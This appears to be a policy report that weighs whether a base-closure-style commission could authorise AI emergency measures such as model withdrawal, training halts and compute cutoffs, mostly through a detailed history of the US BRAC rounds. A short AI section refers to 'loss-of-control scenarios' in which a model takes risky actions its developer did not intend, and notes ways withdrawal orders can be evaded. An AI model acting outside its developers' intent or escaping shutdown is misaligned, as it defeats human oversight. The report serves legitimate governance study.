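# Would a base-closure-style commission work for AI emergency measures?

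## How base-closure commissions work and what an AI emergency measure is

A base-closure commission is an independent panel that draws up a list of military bases to shut. The U.S. president and Congress can accept or reject the list only as a whole. Congress has used this procedure, usually called BRAC (Base Realignment and Closure), in 1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005. The Pentagon had closed no major bases for more than a decade before the first commission, but the first four rounds closed almost a hundred.

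That record made the procedure a popular model for other decisions that hurt some people. *The Limits of Delegation*, by the political scientist Kenneth Mayer (1999), recounts that by the early 1990s legislators had proposed versions of it for farm-advice offices, Amtrak stations, campaign finance and much else, without significant results. An order to stop a dangerous AI system seems like another candidate, because the loss would fall on a few companies and the places that depend on them, while the protection would reach everyone. Whether the procedure would suit such an order depends on what made the commissions work and what the order would have to do.

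### Two votes and a default

Until the 1970s the Pentagon closed bases largely as it saw fit. In 1977 Congress passed a law that required long assessments before any major closure, and opponents could challenge those assessments in court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* (2019), the law in effect stopped the Pentagon from closing large domestic bases.

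Congress solved this problem by separating two votes that it normally takes together. In the first, the enabling vote, it created the procedure, set the criteria and bound itself not to amend the result, before anyone knew which bases would be on the list. The second vote came after the list, under strict rules.

Under the process Congress settled on in 1990, the secretary of defense sends the commission a list of recommended closures, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, checks the data behind them. The commissioners, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, hold open hearings and visit bases. They may remove bases from the list or add others. After about four months, they report to the president, who either accepts the whole list or sends it back. If the president accepts it, Congress has 45 days to object.

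Congress can object only by passing a joint resolution of disapproval, whose wording the law sets in advance. The statute, reprinted in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, forbids amendments and limits debate to two hours. Many accounts treat this up-or-down vote, in which Congress must consider the whole package without changes, as the core of the procedure. Brito (2010) argues in *Running for Cover* that these accounts miss half of it. Congress never has to approve the list, because the closures go ahead unless both houses pass the resolution, a rule best called the disapproval default. Delay, which had protected bases under the 1977 law, therefore allowed them to be closed under the commission. The president can also veto the resolution and has just endorsed the list, so in practice opponents need two-thirds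 of each house.

### The collective dilemma

Mayer describes the old deadlock as a collective dilemma, in which members each make a sensible choice but together produce a result that none of them wants. Suppose, for example, that a country has 100 districts with one base each, and ten of the bases are surplus. Each base costs 100 a year, split equally among the districts, so every district pays 1 towards each base. A base also brings its own district 30 a year in wages and trade.

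| District's position | Share of savings | Loss of local base | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up its own base while all others stay open | +1 | −30 | −29 |
| Loses its base when all ten surplus bases close | +10 | −30 | −20 |
| Keeps its base when all ten close | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Does not yet know which ten will close | +10 | −3 on average | +7 |

The country gains 700 a year from closing the ten, yet no district will volunteer. Closing a single surplus base would leave each of the other 99 districts better off by 1, but their members don't outvote the one because they protect each other's bases for fear of being next. A member who votes to close a colleague's base gains 1 but weakens the custom that protects the member's own base, whose closure would cost 29. If the vote raises the chance of that closure by more than one in 29, or about 3.5 percentage points, the member is better off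 voting no. Almost everyone makes the same calculation, so the surplus bases stay open.

Members of Congress have openly appealed to each other's fear of losing a base. In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee proposed shutting a naval base on Staten Island. Many considered the base superfluous, and several New York Democrats from nearby districts opposed it. *Delegating Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1999) describes how Susan Molinari, a first-term Republican, rallied colleagues whose own bases looked vulnerable by warning, "Your military installation could be next." The House passed her substitute, and the base survived. Congress has protected small facilities too. When the navy tried in 1965 to close a dairy farm that supplied milk to its academy, Congress passed a law that blocked the closure until 1998.

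Legislators weigh the enabling vote differently because it comes before the list. If every district has the same one-in-ten chance of losing its base, every district expects to gain 7, so voting for the procedure serves the district's interest. Closing the ten bases together also reduces the net loss to the districts that lose one, because each gets its share of the savings from the other nine closures.

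Real members were never quite in that position. Some could guess that their bases were weak, and Brito notes that members with likely closures fought the 1988 bill. Politicians also care about more than the money a lost base is worth. In the example, a member will still vote against the commission at even odds if he dreads the loss more than about three and a third times as much as the money warrants. A commission can reduce the political harm to the member, though not the harm to the town, by taking the blame. Senator Phil Gramm of Texas, one of the scheme's originators, described this political cover at a hearing in 1985. He said he could beg for his base, lie down in front of the bulldozers, have an aide drag him clear at the last second, and go home to voters who would compare his defeat to the Alamo.

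### What counts as an AI emergency measure

In this report, an AI emergency measure is a binding order to withdraw a model, halt a training run or cut computing power because of an urgent danger. A model is the trained program behind a service such as a chatbot, and a training run is the long computation that produces it. These orders mostly concern frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time. A company that pauses its own work out of caution has not taken an emergency measure, because nobody compelled it to pause.

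Withdrawing a model is the most familiar of the three forms. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that companies have already revoked or restricted access to their models after comparatively minor incidents. In June 2026, a US government order led the AI company Anthropic to take two models offline. Withdrawal works while the developer controls access. Once outsiders have the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), they can run their own copies, and an order to the developer won't stop them.

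An order to halt training applies to a system that is still unfinished. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) sketches how a single large project might arrange such halts internally. Any member of staff could trigger a first, short stop, longer stops would need more senior approval, and work would resume only after the technical team had argued with evidence that it was safe. A training halt comes too late for a model that already exists. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) make this point in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, which separates the power to restrict training from the power to restrict the use of trained systems.

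Cutting computing power can restrict both the training and the use of AI, since each needs large numbers of specialised chips. A cloud company might suspend the hardware a runaway system needs to spread, or an authority might shut off chips at a data centre. If the data centre serves many customers, either step could also disrupt those unconnected to the emergency.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, offers one trigger for acting on urgent danger. It would let the secretary of homeland security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Rozen (2026) reports in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* that the department could step in during a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model carries out a risky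 action that its developer did not intend. That is narrower than the danger at issue here, because people can also use a model that works exactly as designed to attack a power grid or build a weapon, and a government might want to stop that model just as fast.

In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez argues that the engineering needed to stop an AI system is less difficult than the institutional questions of who may stop what, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. Congress has not passed a general law assigning the power to halt an AI system. A commission modeled on the base-closure commissions would be one way to assign it.

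### Six conditions

A procedure that worked in one place will work in another only if its scope conditions, the circumstances it depends on, hold there too. Six matter for the base-closure procedure: an agreed goal, narrow losses and shared gains, losers not known in advance, trusted fact-finders, narrow and comparable choices, and time to deliberate. Most of them come from people trying to explain, after the closures, why Congress had yielded there and almost nowhere else. They are well-informed explanations of one success and a number of failures, which is weaker evidence than a test. Nobody has shown that a commission must fail if one condition is missing.

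The condition that there be an agreed goal comes from Dorothy Robyn, who oversaw military bases at the Pentagon under President Obama. Robyn (2023), in *Speaker McCarthy*, responds to a proposal to cut federal spending through a similar commission. She names two conditions that base closures met and spending cuts do not. One is that all the players agree that the action is good for the many, though it hurts a few. Mayer writes that by the late 1980s most members of Congress accepted that some bases had to close, as long as they were in somebody else's district. They disagreed about which ones. There is no such agreement on federal spending, and Robyn thinks Congress would be very unlikely to vote to create such a commission. She says the same of climate policy and immigration.

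Her other condition is that individual closures were not tied to wider party or ideological divisions. Local politics was the only obstacle, and doves defended their home bases as fiercely as hawks did. This condition belongs with narrow losses and shared gains, because losses are narrow only if the losers are few and have no large movement behind them. Miller and Whitford (2016) note in *Political Moral Hazard and Bureaucratic Autonomy* that national security protects everyone, while the economic loss from closing a useless base is local.

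In the worked example, the expected gain of 7 exists only before the list is drawn up, so the losers must not be known in advance. Mayer uses the philosopher John Rawls's phrase "veil of ignorance" for a choice people make without knowing how its costs and benefits will be distributed. According to Epstein and O'Halloran, the process appealed to legislators because it was unpredictable but fair beforehand.

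Mayer also argues that the commission needed trusted fact-finders. Members of Congress would give up their power over the list only while they believed that the commission was reasonably objective and independent of both Congress and the executive. They had reason to worry about the executive, because when Congress asked the Pentagon for budget cuts in 1986, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger offered to close three bases, each in the district of a prominent Democrat. The main objection to letting the Pentagon choose alone was that the executive could use closures to punish opponents, which is called executive targeting. Congress therefore required the 1988 commission to draw no more than half its professional staff from people who had recently worked for the Defense Department.

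The demand for narrow and comparable choices rests on a claim Mayer takes from the political scientist Mathew McCubbins, that Congress delegates less power to agents with broader responsibilities. A commission can judge which of two air force bases is less cost-effective, but it has no common measure for comparing a mass-transit subsidy with a student grant. Brito adds that bases were separate units, so the commission could examine them one by one against published criteria. When Congress tried in the 1980s to bind itself to automatic cuts across the whole budget, it postponed the targets as soon as they became painful to meet, then left some programmes out of the count, then raised the targets. Delegation works only if legislators give up the power to reverse the result, and on broad questions they keep it. Mayer thinks they are right to keep it, since even the base commissions, whose results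 he admired, made binding decisions with almost no accountability.

This report adds time to deliberate to the other five, though neither Robyn nor Mayer lists it, because base closures could wait, which may not be true of emergencies. A surplus base wastes money each year it stays open but does not become dangerous overnight, so the procedure could take years. After the commission's four months and Congress's 45 days, the Pentagon had two years to begin the closures and six to finish them. The 2005 round took about ten years from authorisation to completion. Brito credits part of the first round's success to its short calendar, which gave lobbyists little time to organise. The commission had to report by the end of December 1988, about two months after the president signed the law. But it had been at work since May, on bases that the Pentagon had studied for years. An AI project that finds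 evidence of imminent danger may have to stop training at very short notice, and those who must judge the evidence may be seeing it for the first time.

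## The first US base-closure rounds, 1988 to 1993

Congress had not always been able to protect its bases. In the 1960s the defense secretary announced closures in batches, and the bases closed despite protests from the members who lost them. *Institutional Underpinnings of Parochialism* (Twight 1989) reports that the Pentagon announced 954 closures and cutbacks between 1960 and 1969 and carried out all but two. One batch of 95 came two weeks after the 1964 election. After more large batches in 1973 and 1976, Congress passed the law that stopped them. President Ford vetoed the first version in 1976 but signed a second that differed little, and Congress made it permanent in 1977.

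### How the 1977 law stopped closures

The law covered any base with 300 or more civilian employees. The Pentagon had to notify Congress as soon as it considered a base a candidate for closure, so opponents could organise before anyone had made a decision. It then had to study the environmental effects, as the National Environmental Policy Act requires for major federal decisions. It could submit a final decision, with a detailed justification, only after that study, and then had to wait another 60 days.

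The environmental study did most to prevent closures. Representative Dick Armey of Texas, whom Brito quotes, explained in 1988 that a study could take two years and cost over $1 million. Any well-organised group could then sue to make the military redo it, and the second study could fail in the same way. The law also required notice and a delay. *Base Realignments and Closures* (1988), the report of the first base-closure commission, overstates this as a requirement for congressional approval, though a Pentagon spokesman said the law gave Congress the equivalent of a veto.

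Loring Air Force Base in Maine shows how long the law could delay cuts to a base. In 1976 the Pentagon proposed cutting Loring by 83 percent, and in response Maine's members of Congress helped start the campaign for the law. The Pentagon made its decision final in 1979, and Congress's auditors had found the cut economically justified. But Maine's members threatened a special act to block it, and the Pentagon backed off. The members then got Congress to spend so much on new construction at Loring that by 1985 Lawrence Korb, the assistant defense secretary, said closing it no longer made sense.

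The Pentagon proposed no new closures between 1979 and 1985. Congress then loosened the procedure slightly, and in 1987 the Air Force tried to close Mather Air Force Base, near Sacramento. Congress barred it from spending money even to study the closure. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Huge Economic Losses Seen if Bases in State Are Closed* that two local congressmen later added $2.3 million to the Pentagon's budget request for a new flight operations building at Mather.

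### Agreement that some bases had to close

By the mid-1980s, large federal deficits had made surplus bases harder to justify. The Grace Commission, a panel President Reagan set up to find waste in government, reported in 1983 that closing bases could save up to $2 billion a year. It blamed Congress for the lack of closures and proposed that a nonpartisan commission draw up a list of bases to close.

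Members of Congress could support closures for different reasons. Some wanted to cut the deficit, and others wanted to spend the money on civilian programmes. Those who favoured a strong military had less reason to object after 1985, when the defence budget began to shrink and unneeded bases took money from other military needs. Some bases had become embarrassing. Mayer describes Fort Douglas in Salt Lake City, which the army established in 1862 to protect stagecoach and telegraph routes. By the 1980s it had shrunk to one percent of its original size, and much of what remained stood in the middle of a university campus. It was best known for its pleasant surroundings and nearby ski resorts.

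Members of Congress needed to agree only that there were too many bases. Nobody had agreed how many to close, and Congress could leave that number to the commission. The first commission set no savings target and dismissed earlier estimates as rough. It estimated that its own list would save $693.6 million a year, about a third of the Grace Commission's upper figure.

### Why Congress would not let the Pentagon choose

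The simplest solution would have been to repeal the 1977 law and once again let the defense secretary choose which bases to close. But members of Congress feared that the executive branch would target their districts. Brito recounts reports that supported this fear. President Johnson was said to have closed air bases in districts that had voted against him, and President Nixon was said to have done the same to Massachusetts.

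In March 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger gave Congress a list of 22 possible closures. He backed away from it after lawmakers charged that it singled out districts whose representatives were unfriendly to the Pentagon. Barry Goldwater, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, later asked him for a list of bases that he wanted to close and could close. Weinberger offered three sites, all in the districts of leading Democrats: an army laboratory in Watertown, Massachusetts (House Speaker Tip O'Neill), the naval hospital in Philadelphia (William Gray) and a large part of Lowry Air Force Base in Denver (Pat Schroeder). Time magazine called it a token list, chosen to see how serious Congress was.

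Independent commissions later put all three on their lists. *Previous Base Closure Rounds* (1995) includes the laboratory and the hospital among the first commission's major closures, and Lowry followed in 1991. Weinberger may therefore have offered bases that the military could spare. That would not have reassured Congress, because a secretary who wants to hurt opponents can do it by choosing which surplus bases to close. A department that could shut down one AI company's model and leave a rival's running would face the same suspicion, even if the danger were real.

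Korb testified that members of Congress also threatened the Pentagon, telling it on at least ten occasions to leave a base alone if it wanted their votes on something else. The fear of closures as punishment did not depend on who held office. Senator Dale Bumpers of Arkansas said in 1985 that neither Reagan nor Weinberger would close a base to discipline a senator, but that nobody knew who the next president might be.

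### Armey's defeat and the 1988 compromise

Armey was a former economics professor, new to Congress, in the minority party and without a base in his district. In 1987 he proposed that a commission recommend closures and that the defense secretary be able to carry out any of them, free of the 1977 restrictions. The House rejected the plan by 197 votes to 192. According to a newspaper editorial that Brito cites, the plan was ahead by 15 votes when time ran out, but Democratic leaders stopped the clock until they had changed enough votes.

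Armey's plan had let the secretary of defense choose which of the commission's recommendations to accept, so he could still spare friends and punish opponents. The 1988 version required him to accept all of them or none.

Congress also knew who most of the commissioners would be before it gave them any power. Frank Carlucci, Weinberger's successor, consulted lawmakers and named the first nine in May 1988, five months before the bill became law. He chose two former members of Congress as co-chairs, the Republican Jack Edwards and the Democrat Abraham Ribicoff. The deadline for the secretary to accept or reject the list also helped. It fell on January 16, 1989, four days before a new president took office, so the outgoing administration could take much of the blame.

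Four committees still tried to weaken the bill. One proposed change would have required Congress to approve the list. Armey got the House to replace the committees' text with his original language, and the final law did not require approval.

### The laws of 1988 and 1990

Congress enacted the first procedure as the *Defense Authorization Amendments and Base Closure and Realignment Act* (1988). It covered a single round.

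The Pentagon regarded closures as a decision for the executive branch, and in January 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney issued his own list of 55 closures and realignments (changes that move work or units between bases). Democrats charged that 98 percent of the job losses would fall in their districts. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* (2004) recounts that Les Aspin, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, rejected the list and called a new commission the only fair way to draw up another. That November Congress created one through *Public Law 101-510* (1990), which governed the 1991, 1993 and 1995 rounds.

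| Step | 1988 law | 1990 law |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | 12 members, whom the defense secretary appoints | 8 members, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent |
| First list | The commission draws it up | The defense secretary draws it up, using published criteria and a plan for the size of the forces |
| Commission's task | Review all domestic bases and recommend closures | Review the secretary's list and change it where he departed substantially from the plan and criteria |
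| All-or-nothing decision before Congress acts | Defense secretary | President, who may send the list back once |
| Congress's chance to object | 45 days to enact a disapproval | 45 days to enact a disapproval, or less if the session ends first |

The 1991 round followed the second procedure. Cheney announced his list on April 12, and the auditors reported on it in May. The commission sent its own list to President George H. W. Bush on July 1. Bush approved it on July 10, and the House voted on July 30. If he had objected, the commission would have had until August 15 to revise the list. If he had not approved a list by September 1, the round would have ended with no closures.

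Under both laws, opponents could no longer use environmental studies to fight the choice of bases, because the Pentagon didn't need a study to make that choice. It still had to study the effects of carrying out a closure, but not whether the base should close or whether another should close instead.

The first law left Congress in control of the money for closures, which was a serious weakness. Writing just after the first round, Twight predicted that members would use the annual budget to protect their bases, since the Pentagon would have to ask for funds to close them by name. Mayer notes that Congress appropriated money in advance for the later rounds, so members did not have to vote again on each base.

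### The disapproval default and the president's veto

Both laws banned amendments, but they protected the list more by letting it take effect unless Congress passed a resolution disapproving it. If Congress had needed to approve the list, opponents could have defeated it by preventing either chamber from voting or, if every member voted, by winning 218 votes in the House or 51 in the Senate. Under the disapproval rule, they needed those majorities in both chambers, and the president could then veto the resolution.

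Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators. A president who backs the list can therefore save it with the support of just 146 representatives or 34 senators. The ban on amendments does not provide this protection by itself, because a simple majority in either chamber could still vote down a list that needed Congress's approval. If Congress had allowed amendments but kept the rule that the list takes effect unless Congress rejects it, a resolution sparing one base would still have faced a veto.

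Congress could have rejected the first list by a majority vote in each house if the president had agreed. The Los Angeles Times article *Panel Proposes Closing 86 Bases* reported that rejection required a two-thirds vote, but Congress would have needed two-thirds only to override a veto.

In 1965 Congress tried to give itself a much easier way to block closures, something close to a veto by either house. The Supreme Court ruled out such vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration law had let either house cancel the attorney general's decision to allow a person to stay in the country. The House had cancelled the decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay after he overstayed a student visa. The Court held that this changed his legal rights and was therefore a legislative act, which both houses must pass and present to the president.

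After *Chadha*, Congress could have a binding say over the list only by passing a law. It could require a new law either to approve the closures or to stop them. Passing a law is difficult, so this choice decided whether supporters or opponents of closure had the harder task. The committees that amended Armey's bill wanted to require a law approving the closures, but the 1988 act let them proceed unless Congress passed a law to stop them.

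Under the 1990 law, a list the president approved took effect unless Congress enacted a resolution rejecting it, but the president could stop a round by withholding approval. An AI commission with the same rules could not stop a model that the president wanted to keep running.

### What the three rounds achieved

| Round | What the commission recommended | Estimated yearly savings | Action on disapproval |
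|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 86 full closures, 5 partial closures and 54 other changes | $0.7 billion | House rejected it, 43 for and 381 against |
| 1991 | 82 closures and realignments | $1.5 billion | House rejected it, 60 for and 364 against |
| 1993 | 130 closures and 45 realignments | $2.3 billion | Congress did not enact it |

The first list included 16 major closures, Mather among them. Loring followed in 1991, fifteen years after the Pentagon first tried to shrink it.

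Opponents came nowhere near a majority in the House votes of 1989 and 1991, so no president had to use the veto. A list with that much support might also have won a vote of approval, but this is uncertain because refusing to stop a closure is easier to explain to constituents than voting for one. Letting closures proceed by default had a clearer effect in the Senate. Once the House had voted down disapproval, the closures could go ahead without a Senate vote. If the law had required approval, the bases would have stayed open unless the Senate also approved the closures.

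The savings are harder to establish than the closures. In 1994 a group of business executives claimed that 26 of 67 major bases due to close had reopened or never closed. At Carswell Air Force Base in Texas, for instance, the navy moved in after the air force left. The group put the cost of maintaining Carswell at $197 million a year, while the Pentagon put it at $15 million and said the navy had saved money by closing stations elsewhere. The Pentagon also cut its forecast of income from selling the land from $4.1 billion to $1.2 billion, mainly because so much of the land went to other public bodies for free.

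Even without such disputes, savings that arrive late are worth less than they seem. Carlucci told Congress in 1988 that a move costing $240 million and saving $40 million a year would pay for itself in six years. Twight pointed out that the savings would not start until after the fifth year. Discounted at 10 percent a year for the delay, six years of savings would be worth only about $109 million at the outset, and recovering the full cost would take 48 years. The first commission did discount its estimates.

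Despite the disputes, the closures appear to have saved money. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Base Instincts* (2025) estimates that all five rounds, including those of 1995 and 2005, now save $13.8 billion a year after adjustments for inflation and environmental cleanup.

### Political cover and Specter's lawsuit

Under the 1977 law, members of Congress routinely kept their bases open, so a member who lost one had failed where colleagues usually succeeded. Senator Phil Gramm's story of the bulldozer and the Alamo shows how a commission could change that. Twight explains it by distinguishing between claiming credit for a result and taking a position. Voters can blame members for a closure they had the power to stop, but if members had no such power, voters can judge them only on how hard they tried. Gramm told the same hearing that he wanted members to "vote on the principle and not the practice."

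Senator Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania had voted for the 1990 law, but when the 1991 list included the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, he challenged the closure in court and argued the case himself before the Supreme Court. His side's lawyers said that the commission had used improper criteria, kept information off the record until the public hearings were over, and met privately with the navy.

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Senator Arlen Specter in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994). The law that lets courts review federal agencies' decisions did not apply, because the president made the final decision and is not an agency. The president could order the closures even if the defense secretary or the commission had not fully followed the procedure. Four justices added that Congress had deliberately barred itself from removing individual bases from the list, so it could not have meant to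 let judges do so.

Specter lost the case but won praise at home, where a Philadelphia newspaper compared his day in court to an Olympic athlete's comeback. The ruling kept lawsuits from delaying closures as they had under the 1977 law. It also left towns with sound complaints about the commission's methods little chance of stopping a closure in court after the president had approved the list. Specter then proposed letting courts review cases with evidence that someone had fraudulently concealed information. The Senate rejected that as well, after opponents warned that nearly every aggrieved town would sue.

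### Who drew up the 1988 list

Brito gives four reasons for the procedure's success: the commissioners were independent experts, their task was clear, closures went ahead unless Congress disapproved them, and members of Congress had political cover. He thinks the procedure worked best the first time and grew more political afterwards. As evidence, he says the 1988 commission ratified every closure the Pentagon had recommended, while later commissions added bases to the Pentagon's list and removed others. He takes this comparison from a dissertation by Brian Kehl.

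The claim appears to be wrong, because the 1988 law did not provide for a Pentagon list, and the Congressional Research Service identifies the secretary's first list as the major innovation of 1990. According to the first commission's report, its staff sorted more than 2,300 installations into groups with similar missions. For most groups, they rated 21 physical attributes, such as land and facilities, as marginal, acceptable or fully satisfactory. The commission then examined the weaker bases, looked for places to move their work and checked whether the savings would repay the cost within six years. The commission and its staff visited 44 installations, and it called the result its "independent judgment."

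The Pentagon still had considerable influence. The military services supplied the data, advised on how to weight each attribute and suggested where displaced units might go. The commission also accepted their plans for the size of the forces. It found few bases to close in the navy, which was planning for 600 ships, and more in the air force, which was already making cuts. One commissioner, the former senator Thomas Eagleton, accused the navy of stonewalling.

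This weakens Brito's contrast between the first round and the later ones. He notes that in 1991 the commission took four major bases off the Pentagon's list, three of which had a home-state senator on the Armed Services Committee. That may suggest political influence, though four bases are a very small sample. In 1988 there was no Pentagon list, so nobody could see whether the commission had spared a base for political reasons. Brito also says that no member of the relevant defense committees ever had a base closed, but Schroeder sat on the House Armed Services Committee and lost Lowry.

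### Scoring the six conditions

| Condition | 1988 to 1993 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed goal | Met | Members with different aims accepted that there were too many bases |
| Narrow losses and shared gains | Met | Particular towns lost jobs, while the savings went to the whole country |
| Losers not known in advance | Partly met | Congress voted before the final lists, but earlier lists had named likely closures |
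| Trusted fact-finders | Met | Congress knew most of the first commissioners before it voted and created new commissions afterwards |
| Narrow and comparable choices | Met | Staff compared bases that did similar work |
| Time to deliberate | Met | The first base on the 1988 list closed in spring 1991, more than two years after the report |

The commission won trust despite imperfect information. In 1991 the auditors found the army's recommendations well supported, but they could not independently judge the value of the navy's bases because the navy's records were too poor. The commission still accepted most of Defense Secretary Cheney's list, and the House backed the result by six to one. Publishing the auditors' criticism let members see which parts of the evidence were weak.

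The likely losers were easiest to identify in 1990, when Congress created the second commission. Ten months earlier, Cheney had published a list of 55 proposed closures and realignments, so many members already knew that the Pentagon wanted to cut their bases. They may have supported a commission because they expected it to treat them more fairly than Cheney had. If so, members who can guess that they will lose may still accept the procedure, as long as they fear the executive's choice more than the commission's.

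## The 1995 round and the loss of trust in the commission

Congress had accepted three lists of closures by 1993, and the 1990 law provided for one more. The 1995 commission worked much as the earlier ones had, and the House again declined to reject its list. But Congress refused the Pentagon's requests for further rounds in 1997, 1998 and 1999. Government Executive's *Bracing for Closure* (2001) reports that legislators blamed President Clinton, who they said had politicised the process by keeping work at two bases that the commission had voted to close. If that was the real reason, a commission's survival depends not only on honest fact-finding but also on Congress trusting the president to carry out the commission's decisions as intended.

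### Staff limits, audits and open records

Congress had tried to keep the Pentagon from controlling the commission's evidence. The Defense Base Closure and Realignment Act of 1990, as it stood in 1995, limited people on loan from the Pentagon to a third of the commission's personnel and a fifth of its professional analysts, and barred them from leading review teams.

The Pentagon had to choose bases to close by eight published criteria, which Congress could have rejected beforehand. Four concerned military value and took priority. The other four were how long a closure would take to pay for itself, its effect on the local economy, its effect on the environment, and the ability of nearby towns to support the forces.

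The military also had to vouch for its data. According to *The 1995 Process and Procedures* (1995), a chapter of the commission's final report, the person in the navy who first supplied a figure certified it as accurate and complete, as did each superior up the chain of command. Navy auditors then checked the figures. The General Accounting Office, as Congress's auditor was then called, audited the Pentagon's list and also lent the commission ten analysts to work there full-time.

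The Defense Base Closure and Realignment Commission (1995) held 16 regional hearings and 13 in Washington, and its members and staff made 206 visits to 167 military sites. It made its data and hearing transcripts public, so a town that disliked the result could check the figures behind it.

### Comparing bases and estimating savings

The military, like the first commission's staff, compared each base only with others that did similar work. The navy sorted 830 installations and activities into 27 groups and compared each group's capacity with what the future fleet would need. Eight groups had little or no surplus, so the navy left them alone. In the other 19, it scored every base for military value. Analysts could compare one shipyard's score with another's, but not with a training school's.

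The navy then looked for combinations of bases that would provide enough capacity without lowering a group's average military value. Senior officers and officials adjusted these combinations using their own judgement, which left some room for favouritism. They identified 174 possible closures and moves and ran each through the COBRA (Cost of Base Realignment Actions) computer model.

COBRA estimated what a closure would cost and save. Some inputs were the same for every base, such as civilian pay and the cost per mile of moving equipment. Others were particular to the base, such as the number of people who would move and the new buildings they would need. The model calculated how many years the savings would take to repay the cost. It also calculated the closure's net present value, which is the value today of all the savings minus all the costs. In simplified form, if a closure costs C at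 the outset and saves S a year for 20 years, and the discount rate is r, then:

net present value = −C + S/(1+r) + S/(1+r)² + … + S/(1+r)²⁰

Suppose a closure costs $300 million and saves $60 million a year. It pays for itself in five years, and at a discount rate of 5 percent its net present value is about $450 million. If it actually costs $400 million and saves $40 million a year, it takes ten years and its net present value is only about $100 million. Fairly ordinary errors in the inputs can remove most of the benefit.

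The Pentagon made many such errors in 1995. Between February and June it revised its estimates for 64 of its 146 recommendations. It had generally set costs too low and savings too high. After these revisions and the removal of four sites, the expected savings fell from $1.77 billion a year to $1.57 billion. The commission's staff tracked the changes before the final votes and examined nearly 400 COBRA runs. Communities submitted about a tenth of these, using the Pentagon's own model to challenge its estimates, and some of their runs exposed important problems.

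### Kelly and McClellan

The commission's sharpest disagreement with the Pentagon was over the air force's five maintenance depots, large plants that overhaul aircraft. Most were running at about half their capacity. The air force wanted to keep all five and shrink each one, but the General Accounting Office doubted that this would save money or solve the surplus capacity problem. If all five depots were the same size and half full, three could handle the work at about 83 percent of their capacity.

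In June 1995 the commission voted to close the two depots it rated least efficient, at McClellan Air Force Base near Sacramento and Kelly Air Force Base in San Antonio. Neither had been on the Pentagon's list. Mayer puts the civilian job losses at about 11,000 at McClellan and 12,000 at Kelly, the largest of any closures in the four rounds. Their work was to move to depots in Utah, Oklahoma and Georgia. California and Texas, the states losing the work, were important in the 1996 presidential election.

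Clinton could not strike just two bases from the list, and rejecting the whole list would put at risk savings that the commission estimated at $19.3 billion over 20 years. The White House nevertheless hinted that he might reject it. Then the Pentagon proposed "privatization in place", under which the bases would officially close but private contractors would take over the work and keep most of the jobs there. Clinton approved the list on July 13. According to the Congressional Research Service, he told Congress that California had suffered about half the defence job losses of the earlier rounds, although it had only about 15 percent of the military workforce. He also warned that he would treat any attempt to restrict privatisation as a violation of the base-closure law.

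Clinton had some grounds for thinking privatisation was allowed. After the 1993 commission voted to close an air force repair centre in Newark, Ohio, the air force hired a contractor to continue the work there. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Base Closure Flap* (1998) adds that Alan Dixon, who chaired the 1995 commission, later said privatisation was within the scope of its decision. But closing two depots was meant to fill the other three with their work. Representative James Hansen of Utah, whose state expected some of that work, argued that Clinton's plan broke the law.

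The all-or-nothing rule governed only whether the president accepted the list, so it did not stop him from accepting every closure and then undoing much of the effect of two of them. A president could undercut an AI emergency measure in the same way, by accepting an order to withdraw a model and then letting a contractor run it for a government agency.

In September 1995, the House rejected the resolution of disapproval by 343 to 75, according to Mayer, though the Congressional Research Service counts 345 votes against it. This was the narrowest margin of the three House votes, at less than five to one. But support for disapproval was already growing before Clinton intervened. It rose from 10 percent of votes in 1989 to 14 percent in 1991, then reached 18 percent in 1995. The vote is also a poor measure of anger at Clinton, since members who wanted the depot work to move had good reason to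 let the list stand.

In October 1996, less than three weeks before the election, Clinton told workers at Kelly that for five more years the base would keep the jobs it would have had without the closure.

### Political influence before Clinton's intervention

The bases that the commission spared in 1993 and 1995 fit the pattern that Brito, drawing on Brian Kehl's dissertation, describes for 1991. This casts doubt on the belief of Clinton's critics that the process had been free of politics before he corrupted it. It also casts doubt on the even more generous view in *Another BRAC Now* (2018) that all four rounds let the military make decisions without undue political interference.

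| Round | Bases spared in Kehl's count | Those with a home-state senator on a relevant defence committee |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 4 | 3 |
| 1993 | 9 | 8 |
| 1995 | 5 | 5 |

Whether 16 out of 18 is suspicious depends on how many bases on the Pentagon's original lists had a senator on one of these committees. If half did and the commission spared bases at random, the chance of getting 16 or more would be less than one in a thousand. If three-quarters did, the chance would be about one in seven. The higher share is plausible, because senators from states with many bases have good reason to seek these seats. Kehl also seems to have counted only major bases. In 1995 the commission left out 23 of the Pentagon's 146 recommendations, four of them at the defense secretary's own request.

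A statistical study could settle this by comparing the spared bases with similar ones that closed. *The Impact of Political Factors on Military Base Closures* examines political influence, but its data are from 2005, after Congress had changed the rules, so it can't confirm or refute Kehl's account of the 1990s.

Kehl has better evidence from 1993, because the list can be compared before and after the lobbying. A newspaper obtained the Pentagon's internal recommendations about a week before the commission was due to receive them. Members of Congress lobbied hard that week, and three California sites disappeared from the list: McClellan, the Long Beach Naval Shipyard and the Presidio of Monterey. But the Pentagon, not the commission, gave way, and two years later the commission voted to close McClellan and Long Beach.

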